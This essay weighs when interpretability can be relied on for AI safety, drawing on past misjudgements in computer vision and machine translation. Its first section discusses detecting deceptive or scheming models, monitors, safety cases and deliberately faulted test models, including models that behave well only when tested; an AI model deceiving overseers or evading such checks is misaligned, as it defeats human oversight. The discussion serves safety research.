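# Past underestimates of difficulty in AI and what they imply for when interpretability can be relied on for safety

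## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what would it take to rely on it for safety?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI. Before giving a network serious work, developers want to know whether anything inside it could lead it to deceive or harm its users. They can answer part of this question by testing, but a network that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, or behaves well only when tested, can still pass. Interpretability researchers hope to answer the rest by examining the network's computations directly.

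People disagree about when interpretability will be reliable enough to use for safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, aims to have tools that reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Sceptics think the work is harder than its supporters expect. AI researchers have misjudged difficulty before. They expected machine translation, computer vision and common-sense reasoning far sooner than they arrived, and in recent years many have overestimated the difficulty of problems that were soon solved. This record raises the question of how far to trust any date for reliable interpretability.

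One way to forecast when interpretability will be dependable is to treat past underestimates of difficulty in AI as a reference class, which is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Insurers do this when they price a young driver's policy from the accident records of other young drivers. The method only helps if the new case resembles the old ones and the event being forecast is clearly defined. "Dependable interpretability" is not yet clearly defined, since people want to use it for very different jobs.

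### Why nobody can simply read a trained network

When a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it runs code that one programmer wrote and another can find. A language model's abilities instead come from billions of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Developers run text through the model, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Amodei quotes the researcher Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

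Anyone with a copy of the weights can print out every number and follow every multiplication. But the numbers come without labels, and the method a network learns in training may be nothing like the one a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would do this with ordinary arithmetic, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

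Working back from the numbers to the method is a kind of reverse engineering. Researchers have to choose how to break the network into parts, which is itself a problem, then guess what each part does and test the guesses.

### Features, superposition and probes

The obvious parts are the neurons. A neuron is a place in the network that holds one number at a time, and a large number means that the neuron is active. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, so that an observer could watch the horse neuron and know when the topic was horses. Mostly it doesn't work like that. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a typical neuron responds to several things with no apparent connection. Part of the reason seems to be superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept a neuron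 of its own. A concept gets a direction in the network's activity instead, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and researchers call such a direction a feature. (The notion is still loose. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call it "fuzzy".)

Two neurons representing three concepts, say horses, Texas and hesitation, are enough to show how superposition can work. If the two neurons' values are the axes of a graph, each concept can be an arrow of length one, with the arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for horses, (−0.5, 0.87) for Texas and (−0.5, −0.87) for hesitation. We read off a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of the concept's arrow and adding the results. When the text is only about horses, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative ones leaves the right answer. When the text is about both horses and Texas, each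 reads 0.5 and hesitation reads −1, so the signal is weaker but still correct. When all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at the same time. The first neuron also responds to all three concepts, which is why studying single neurons reveals so little.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the packing. It is a second network, which researchers train on recordings of the first network's activity. It takes in the activity *x*, a list with one number per neuron, and turns it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. Then it rebuilds a copy of *x*, written *x̂*, by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry. In a common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

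‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They work out afterwards what each entry stands for, by reading the passages that activate it most or by having a language model read them. They can't make sense of some entries. The copy is also never perfect, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the missing part can contain concepts that the autoencoder had no capacity to learn.

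Probes start instead with a concept that the researcher has already picked. To build a probe for dishonesty, a researcher collects texts labeled "honest" or "dishonest", runs them through the model, records the activity of its neurons, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each neuron a fixed weight, adds up the weighted activity and converts the total into a probability. Running the probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has already processed the text. The weakness is that a probe picks up correlations. If all the dishonest examples came from spy stories, the probe may detect spy stories rather than dishonesty, and testing it on more examples of the same sort won't reveal that.

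### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the idea with an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

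To find out which, the researchers built a stand-in for the model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, calls it a "replacement model", in which a more interpretable component replaces some of the original's machinery. Here that component had 30 million features, each active only rarely. The researchers could then trace which features raised the activity of which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that pushes the output towards the name of a capital city. That group and the Texas features together activated features for answering "Austin". A more direct shortcut ran alongside this two-step route.

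A diagram of a stand-in doesn't establish much about the original, so the researchers then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with things that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas sentence, turned the Texas features down and the California features up, and the model answered "Sacramento".

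That result would be hard to explain if the Texas step were an illusion. But it covers only one sentence and its close variants. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

### Four levels of reliance

Whether a finding of that kind is good enough depends on its use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses the possible uses of interpretability and how much confidence each requires. This discussion suggests four levels of reliance, from least to most demanding: an aid to investigation, a detector with a known error rate, evidence in a safety argument, and proof that a problem is absent.

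When interpretability is used to aid an investigation, it only has to produce good leads. Suppose a chatbot has started telling users that they misremember their own words, and an engineer wants to know why. A tool shows that features related to fiction are active in those conversations. The engineer can then check the idea in other ways, such as changing the prompt or looking through the training data, and if it was wrong, they have only lost an afternoon. Low-confidence methods are good enough for this if the user is skilled and treats the output with suspicion. But they should still do better than the same engineer could in the same time without looking inside the model, and a tool can fail that test.

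A detector with a known error rate has to work without an expert's help, and the hard part is knowing how often it misses a real case and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, ten of which involve real deception, and its detector errs 1% of the time in each direction. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. The detector may still be useful if a slower and better check follows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes something similar, in which monitors that use few resources pass suspicious cases to monitors that use more. But the company can only design such a system if it knows both error rates, and it can only measure them on examples that somebody has labelled correctly.

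For deception, correct labels are hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling a model deceptive is a claim about its beliefs and goals, which often can't be determined from its behaviour. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. The dangerous sort of AI deception resembles the poker player's, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Role-play also makes labelling harder. One popular test set casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After word of a possible breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that all was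 well, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction rather than lying. A detector that doesn't flag this response might therefore be right, in which case counting it as a miss would make the measured error rate wrong.

At the next level, interpretability becomes evidence in what engineers call a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), borrowing from a Ministry of Defence standard, defines this as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. At this level, it starts to count as evidence when a detector doesn't raise an alarm. Although an alarm from a mediocre detector is still worth investigating, the absence of one is a poor reason to release a powerful system.

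Roger Grosse has sketched how a safety case based on interpretability might work, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill has written a critique explaining what it would require. Under the sketch, developers find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them while the model is in use. If those features become active more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. These features are hard to find because sparse autoencoders and similar methods generally learn only features that occur in the data, and a feature of high concern by definition hardly ever occurs in ordinary use. Researchers would have to provoke it, perhaps by feeding the model transcripts of bad behaviour from elsewhere, or by disturbing its internal activity until it behaves badly. They would then have to show that the same feature would become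 active in a real case. Goldowsky-Dill thinks they could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but that high confidence would be difficult. A defender of the sketch agreed that finding such features is an open problem, and suggested that combinations of features might work better than single ones. For example, developers could check whether intent to harm is active while the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not.

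Proving that a problem is absent requires even more. One approach, called enumerative safety, is to split a model into all of its features, inspect each one, and, if none is dangerous, conclude that the model will stay safe even in situations unlike any it has encountered. This works only if researchers miss no features and interpret every one correctly. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguments of this kind, rates the interpretability argument as strong in principle but hard to make strong in practice, because the tools may lack the resolution to detect the dangerous part. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which gives some idea of the resolution required. The other approach is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system will not do some specified thing on any possible input. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,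 this is feasible only for small networks, although proofs about parts of larger systems might be attainable.

A forecast that interpretability will "work" by some year could be right about leads for engineers and wrong by decades about proof.

### "Exists" and "all"

The levels differ largely in the logical form of the claims they require. Jan Betley, in *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, observes that the field's results so far have the form "there exists", while safety may need the form "for all". Researchers can point to a sentence about horses and show that a horse feature is active. They would need a way to tell, for any sentence, whether it is about horses. That can be much harder, just as telling whether an arbitrary substance causes cancer is much harder than knowing that one particular substance does.

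The same gap exists for harmful mechanisms. To show that a model contains one, a researcher needs to find it, and can then confirm it as in the Dallas experiment, by suppressing it and checking whether the bad behaviour stops. Showing that a model contains none is harder, because the researcher has to rule out every candidate on every input, including candidates that nobody has thought of. Suppose a team finds a deception feature and checks that it is active in a hundred lies. The team still doesn't know whether the model can lie by some other route while that feature is inactive.

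The replies to Betley's post have some force. One was that medicine does not require proof of "for all" claims. Only a twenty-year trial could strictly rule out that a new drug will kill its users after twenty years, yet regulators approve drugs sooner than that without disaster. Interpretability researchers could build confidence in a similar way, for example by deliberately making faulty models and testing whether their tools find the faults. A contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* agreed that guarantees look hopeless, but thought this was true of every method because neural networks are far too complex, and concluded that safety plans should not depend on guarantees.

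If that is right, Betley's objection counts against proof of absence but not against the lower levels. That doesn't make them easy to reach, though. Confidence in medical treatments rests on large trials and long follow-up, and the equivalent for interpretability is worth working out.

### How many faulty models would it take?

Suppose researchers make *n* faulty models, each independently of the others, and a detector catches every one. Let *p* be the detector's true miss rate, meaning the share of all such models that it would fail to catch. The chance of catching all *n* is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high miss rate would make a perfect run very unlikely, so the natural question is how high *p* could be before the chance of a perfect run drops to 5%:

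(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Faulty models tested, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial came to harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not show that the drug is harmless, and suggests reporting 3/n.

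Catching 30 out of 30 faulty models only supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%. Supporting a claim of "below about 1%" takes 300 faulty models with no misses, and a single miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The bound shrinks as the number of faulty models tested grows but never reaches zero, so no amount of this kind of testing can prove that a method never misses.

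The test also depends on the faulty models being made independently. If a team makes 300 faulty models by applying one recipe to one starting model, the results may well share the same internal flaw, and the test is then closer to a test of one model than of 300. Similarly, if the team wants to know how often a faulty model gets through, a thousand conversations with each of ten faulty models still count as a sample of ten.

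The 3/n bound covers only models like the ones in the test, which were faulty because somebody made them so. People worry about models that go wrong unprompted in ordinary training. Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that deliberately faulty models would get round the labelling problem, but became less hopeful. Fine-tuning, the extra training that researchers use to put a fault in, shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, so it may produce a reflex rather than the strategic behaviour that is the real danger. Such models often do not persist in hiding their lies, and simply asking "did you just lie to me" can work very well for detecting them. Researchers can train the models to hide lies better, but then it becomes hard to check whether they implanted the false belief they intended, because the model no longer shows it.

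Smith and colleagues say that a detector built on artificial faults might still work perfectly well on natural ones, but that nobody can test whether it does without natural examples. Goldowsky-Dill considers getting one by catching the first model that really does scheme against its developers and studying it. He calls this "a risky game to be playing", and it would provide only one example.

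## What did the 1966 Summer Vision Project promise, and how wrong was it?

The usual account of AI's most famous misjudgement is only partly true. In that account, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a student in 1966 to solve computer vision over the summer. Randall Munroe gives another version in the hover text of *Tasks*, a 2014 xkcd web comic, where Minsky gave a couple of undergraduates the summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera, and people were still working on it half a century later.

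The real document behind the story is by Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, and not by Minsky himself. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), dated 7 July, proposed using the group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert hoped the result would be a landmark in pattern recognition.

### The plan

Papert set three goals. The first was to divide a camera's picture into regions that were probably objects, regions that were probably background, and "chaos". The second was to describe the regions, and the third was to name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. He picked this task partly because it would split into sub-problems that people could work on independently. But he warned that the first two goals were "inseparable in practice", because a program can't tell an object from its background without a good deal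 of analysis of shapes and surfaces.

Papert's goal for July was a system that could analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders. The objects would not overlap, each face would have its own uniform colour or texture, and the background would be plain. In August the first priority was objects of the same shapes with more complicated surfaces and backgrounds. His examples were a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, and a cylindrical battery. After that, the workers would move on to "objects like tools, cups, etc."

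Papert divided the ten parts of the work among nine people, with two more as advisers. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings and was assigned to four of the parts. Leslie Lamport was to write a program to track which areas of the picture the system had already examined. Adolfo Guzman, William Henneman and Sussman were to work on naming the objects.

To recognise a cylinder, for example, the system would start with three brightness readings for each point of the picture, taken through colour filters. It would use these to compute properties such as colour and texture, then join neighbouring points with similar properties into regions. For each region it would keep a list of facts, including size, boundary and neighbours. Other programs would then trace the boundary and cut it into segments. If all went well, the cylinder would come out as two faces: a smooth convex one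 (the top), and one with two straight, parallel sides and two curved, parallel sides. A rule containing this pattern would match the list, and the system would report a cylinder.

### How much of the legend is true?

On the project's fiftieth anniversary, Sweeney (2016) sent an email titled *50 years of computer vision* to his colleagues at a computer vision laboratory in California. He wrote that MIT had thought object recognition simple enough to give to undergraduates as a summer project. Matthew Turk, a vision researcher on the same mailing list, replied that he had heard Minsky's own account in a class, and that the group were "not so naïve". He said they had one specific early project in mind, not computer vision or even object recognition in general, and had put Sussman in charge because they wanted fresh eyes.

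This is a second-hand recollection from a man who had reason to play down the episode, but Papert's text supports most of it. The project had eleven people rather than one student, and handling balls and bricks on a plain background is much easier than "solving vision". Papert fixed the plan only for the first phase, which ran to some point in July, and invited everyone to help decide on the second. He gave no odds of success, and the August goals look more like a hope than a commitment.

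But Minsky's defence doesn't cover everything on the list. Cups and tools come in many shapes, and a program that could name them against complicated backgrounds would have solved most of the problem of recognising everyday objects. Papert scheduled that program for the end of the summer. So the legend exaggerates what the group promised, but it is about right that someone badly misjudged how long recognising such objects would take.

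*Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966) is one of the few records of the summer itself. Lamport, who later won the Turing Award for his work on distributed computing, wrote the 25 pages that October to document his programs. He began by assuming a square array of numbers that describes a scene. In a later note, he recalled doing Lisp programming for a vision project but did not remember the document. He judged it to be of no technical interest, except as proof that he was already writing precise documentation.

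### What the system could do by 1968

The easiest part of the plan went well. In 1973, Minsky and Papert dated the group's first tower-building programs to 1965–1966 in their *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (ARPA was the Pentagon's research agency). These programs could see real blocks through a camera if the lighting was clear and no block hid another. So when Papert wrote his memo, the group either had a machine that could see simple bricks or was close to having one, which probably made the next steps look small.

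Naming objects was further behind. Guzman (1967), in *A Primitive Recognizer of Figures in a Scene*, described a program that could find objects matching a given description, whatever their position or size. The program received the scene as symbols, not from a camera, and assumed that the symbols were free of errors. It recognised only objects that nothing else obstructed.

In the spring of 1968 the group demonstrated a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm. According to Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968), it could find blocks of various sizes and shapes on a table and stack them into a tower or sort them by size, without step-by-step instructions. By then Minsky had become careful about forecasts, and he told the magazine that the group did not like to predict how far AI could go with current ideas, because a problem could seem insurmountable until somebody found a simple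 idea that solved it.

Guzman had meanwhile made real progress on telling objects apart. His doctoral thesis, Guzman-Arenas (1968), *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, presented methods for splitting a scene into separate bodies and for finding its background. His program, SEE, worked on line drawings and examined the points where lines meet. Three lines that meet in a Y usually mark the corner of a single object, so SEE linked the three faces around that point. A line that stops against another, making a T, usually means that one object passes behind another, so SEE treated this as evidence against a link. It then grouped faces with enough links between them into one object. SEE did this without descriptions of particular shapes such as cubes or pyramids, and it could separate the objects in some quite complicated piles.

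### What had proved hard

SEE needed a line drawing, and producing one from the camera's picture turned out to be a large part of the problem. Minsky and Papert (1969), in their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, called the history of edge-finding programs "long and inconclusive".

An example from Arnold Griffith, a member of the group, shows why. He pointed the camera at a very simple scene of three cubes, painted dull white, against a dark background and under one lamp. He then measured the brightness along horizontal lines and looked for sudden changes. Some came from the cubes' outer edges, their inner edges, and the crack between two of them. Others came from a shadow, a spot of dirt on a corner, and the reflection of one cube in the top of another. A program for finding the cubes' outlines had to keep the changes from the edges and the crack and ignore the rest, and the inner edges often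 gave only small signals. Real scenes add textures, decorations, stronger reflections and objects that hide one another.

Minsky and Papert thought that most earlier attempts had failed because of how researchers organised the work. Typically, a program ran in five stages: it cleaned up the picture, strengthened its features, extracted edges, grouped them into objects, and identified the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next. If every stage got 95% of scenes right, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would get only about 77% right (0.95⁵). In practice the results were worse, because a program often couldn't tell whether something was an edge from that spot alone. It also needed the object's identity, which wasn't determined until the last stage. Papert had noticed a small case of this in 1966, when he called his first two goals inseparable, and three years later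 the same difficulty affected every stage.

The group tried to fix this by having the later stages send requests back to the earlier ones. Griffith built a line-finder that often missed real lines but seldom reported false ones. A second program checked whether the lines made up reasonable shapes and, if they didn't, marked where a line might be missing. The first program then rechecked those places with slower, more sensitive tests. This helped, but only in scenes made of blocks.

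Minsky and Papert (1970), in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, wanted a system that could handle scenes such as a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones. They admitted that their working systems did well only in artificially clean scenes, with very simple objects and few shadows or reflections. They understood fairly well what shading reveals about curved surfaces, knew less about reflections, and wrote that they "still scarcely understand textures at all". Guzman's program SEE often failed on repetitive patterns such as walls of blocks. About a year later, in their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) wrote that overlapping and partly hidden objects concerned them most. They also faulted SEE for having no way to use knowledge of which shapes are common or plausible.

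### Cups again, in 1973

By June 1973 the group had the most powerful system available for scenes of flat-faced solids, in the judgement of Minsky and Papert. But up to then it could deal only with such solids, and only if their surfaces were uniform. Balls and cylinders had been on Papert's list for July 1966, and the laboratory's main vision system still couldn't handle them. (Individual researchers had done better on particular pieces. Berthold Horn, for instance, had a program that worked out the surface of an evenly coloured sphere from its shading.)

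The August list also reappeared as future work. One student proposed a robot that would find cups, a coffee pot and a bowl of sugar cubes in no special arrangement on a table, and make a cup of coffee to order. The main milestone was a machine that could take an instruction in ordinary English to check an unfamiliar circuit board and replace a faulty part. To do that, its vision system would have to handle curves, highlights, colours, stripes and shadows, most of which are also found on a cigarette pack and a battery.

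This time Minsky and Papert gave a time limit. They declined to predict when they would pass each milestone, but said they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years". A forecaster would call that a high-confidence forecast for 1976. It is far better evidence of misjudgement than the famous memo, because they had seven years of experience with the problem, had written candidly about their failures, and were still wrong by decades. In the late 1980s another MIT team, Poggio, Geiger and colleagues, still found in *The MIT Vision Machine* that biological vision systems "greatly outperform computer vision programs".

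### From blocks to photographs

Objects with printed surfaces were the first that computers could recognise. In 1999 the Canadian researcher David Lowe showed that a computer could find a particular object in a cluttered scene by matching many small, distinctive patches of its surface with patches from a stored picture. The object could be partly hidden, because some of the patches would still be in view. The method suited things like cigarette packs, because the writing and coloured bands that Papert had listed as complications made the pack easy to find.

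Plain cups were harder, because two makes of cup might not share a single patch. Researchers eventually gave up on writing rules for what a cup looks like and instead trained neural networks on labelled photographs. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including cups, hammers and screwdrivers, after training on about 1.2 million examples. A network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto had the right answer among its five best guesses for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best entry scored above 96%, slightly better than a person who had practised for the test.

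Munroe's comic appeared in the middle of this, in September 2014. In it, a programmer says that checking whether a photograph shows a bird will take a research team and five years. Within about a month, engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr put a tool online that did this check. They were this quick because they already had trained image recognisers. Many people hadn't noticed that the problem had become easy, because they had spent so long laughing at the optimism of 1966.

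Papert's first goal, picking out everything in a photograph, took a few years longer to reach than putting one label on it. Szeliski (2022), in the standard textbook *Computer Vision*, illustrates it with a 2017 method that can outline each person and object in a complex scene. Even so, he described the general state of this art as "moderate success" and thought a computer was still far from explaining a picture as well as a two-year-old can. One reason he gives for the difficulty is that a picture doesn't contain enough information to settle what is in the scene, so the viewer has to supply the rest from knowledge of how the world usually looks.

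### How wrong was it, goal by goal?

The error ranges from almost nothing to nearly half a century, depending on which line of the plan one looks at.

| What Papert planned | Target | When it worked | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plain bricks on a plain background | July 1966 | Between 1966 and spring 1968 | At most two years |
| The same with balls and cylinders | July 1966 | After June 1973, for MIT's main system | About seven years or more |
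| Objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, on complex backgrounds | August 1966 | About 1999 | About 33 years |
| Tools and cups | August 1966 | From 2012 | About 46 years |

The later dates are rough because they depend on how often a program must be right before we say it works. A stricter standard would move them later, but no reasonable standard would put the dates in the last two rows anywhere near 1966.

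Papert's three general goals had different outcomes. Separating objects from their background worked for drawings of blocks by 1968, and for ordinary photographs about fifty years after the memo. Naming objects followed a similar course, from Guzman's symbols in 1967 to the ImageNet networks. The goal of describing regions was never quite met in the form Papert had in mind. A trained network builds internal descriptions of shapes and textures as it turns a picture into a label, but not as a list of properties that anyone can simply read.

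"The Summer Vision Project" set out steps that look evenly spaced on paper, with bricks in July, a cigarette pack in early August, and cups after that. The gap between the first step and the second turned out to be about fifteen times as long as the work on the first. The group could learn very little from its success with bricks about how far away cups were, because the July scenes left out nearly everything that later proved difficult.

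### How dependable is machine vision in 2026?

Engineers have relied on machine vision for years in narrow jobs. Szeliski mentions reading postal codes, checking machine parts and recognising fingerprints. In a factory, engineers can choose the lighting, and they know roughly what will pass in front of the camera. They can measure the error rate on thousands of typical pictures and expect it to hold the next day.

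Open-ended vision has also improved a lot since Szeliski wrote. The leading general-purpose AI models can name the things in a photograph of a littered desk and answer questions about them, so they can handle the kind of scene that Minsky and Papert had hoped in 1970 a machine would handle.

A model that nearly always recognises a cup is good enough to sort holiday photographs. Driving requires greater reliability, because a car meets an enormous variety of scenes and missing a single pedestrian can be fatal. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The other sensors can still detect an object the cameras miss.

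## Why was machine translation thought to be five years away in 1954?

Machine translation had a much more public start than Papert's project, whose memo circulated inside one laboratory. On 7 January 1954, reporters and government officials watched a computer turn Russian into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. The story was on the front page of the New York Times the next morning. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

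The organisers predicted that computers would be doing useful translation within five years. They could point to a working program, but it had very little to do with translating ordinary text, and hardly anyone watching could have known that.

### Sixty sentences

IBM and Georgetown University ran the demonstration jointly. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that Dostert attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came home convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

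The computer was an IBM 701, which cost $500,000 and took up about as much floor space as a tennis court. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto cards in Latin letters, and seconds later a printer produced the English translation. The machine translated more than 60 sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT". About 20 covered other topics, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and reporters preferred those.

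The program used six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, with word stems and endings counted separately. Each dictionary entry had one or two English translations and up to three code numbers. The first code determined which rule the program applied. When a rule required checking neighbouring entries, the program looked for a match among their second and third codes.

To translate the phrase *vyelyichyina ugla*, "magnitude of angle", the program split the second word into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The entry for *ugl-* listed "coal" as its first translation and "angle" as its second, and its first code, 121, called up Rule 2. Under that rule, the program chose the first translation if the next entry contained the code 221 and the second if it contained 222. The entry for *-a* contained 222, so the program chose "angle". For *uglya*, the ending *-ya* would have led it to "coal".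 The first code for *-a*, 131, called up a different rule, which put "of" in front of "angle".

This rule is real and gives the right answer for a good reason, but the problem it solves is partly artificial. Hutchins points out that Russian has separate words for angle (*ugol*) and coal (*ugol'*), which take different endings. A Russian reader would therefore know that *ugla* refers to an angle. The stem was ambiguous only because the program had cut off the ending.

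The sentences also avoided most of what makes Russian hard to translate. None was a question or contained a negative particle or subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a translator has to work out where English needs them, but Garvin chose sentences whose translations needed very few. No word had more than two possible translations, and the rules took only adjacent items into account.

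### Five years, perhaps three

IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, quotes Dostert's prediction that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He was more careful than his later reputation suggests. He said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other, and he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He also expected to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field. Still, covering important areas of several languages by 1959 was an ambitious goal.

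Dostert also estimated that the work would take 100 rules to govern 20,000 words, according to *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954), a report for the New York Herald Tribune. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 items, or about 42 items per rule. At 200 words per rule, each rule would have had to cover nearly five times as many words as in the demonstration. There was no obvious reason to expect this. If anything, a bigger dictionary should need more rules per word, since common words have many meanings and each new entry can break a rule that used to work.

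Ubell added that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", choosing the right meanings of "taxied" and "apron". Nobody knows whether this promise came from Dostert or from the reporter. This is much harder than translating sentences about coal and angles, because "apron" is spelled the same whether it means a garment or a piece of tarmac.

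The forecast seemed reasonable partly because the output was such good English. Garvin (1967) later explained in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* how he had managed this. Where choosing the right word would have needed a rule that the program didn't have, he put a translation that suited the test sentences straight into the dictionary. He assumed that somebody could write the missing rules later without disturbing the existing ones.

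The forecast depended on that assumption, which proved wrong once full-scale research began. In 1956 Georgetown received money for this research from the CIA, by way of the National Science Foundation. The new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them, so the demonstration was not the early version of a translation system that it had appeared to be.

IBM's press release contained one warning, which few of the reporters mentioned. IBM wrote that even this small piece of two languages had required two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

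Other researchers were scornful at the time, and some suspected a trick. Hutchins thinks the chemistry sentences were a fair test of the rules, and that the program could have handled more sentences of the same patterns with a bigger dictionary. But Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to make the other 20 or so sentences come out right. Dostert may have believed his forecast, but he also had an incentive to be optimistic because he wanted to attract research funds, which he did.

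### "The box was in the pen"

The most famous attack on these hopes came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. He believed that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending about $3 million a year. After visiting most of the American groups that autumn, he concluded in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that many of them were pursuing a goal they could not reach.

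Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. He meant translation as good as an average qualified translator's, with no person correcting the result. His argument, in the appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), depends on one very simple sentence.

Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the meaning of "pen" in the sentence "The box was in the pen." The sentence appears in a short story about a boy called John, just after he finds the toy box he was looking for and just before we learn that he is happy. Suppose that "pen" can mean only a thing to write with or an enclosure for small children. Every competent reader of English knows at once that John's box was in a playpen.

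Grammar doesn't help, because both kinds of pen are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. The surrounding words don't settle it either, although many people thought they should. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started the field, argued that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear if you look at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader, and that Weaver had applied it to computers without noticing the difference. The reader also uses knowledge of how big things are, in this case that toy boxes are smaller than playpens and larger than fountain pens.

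He had a second example for people who hoped to solve the problem with lists of related words. Suppose a program translates "pen" as a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because the two words are near each other in both sentences.

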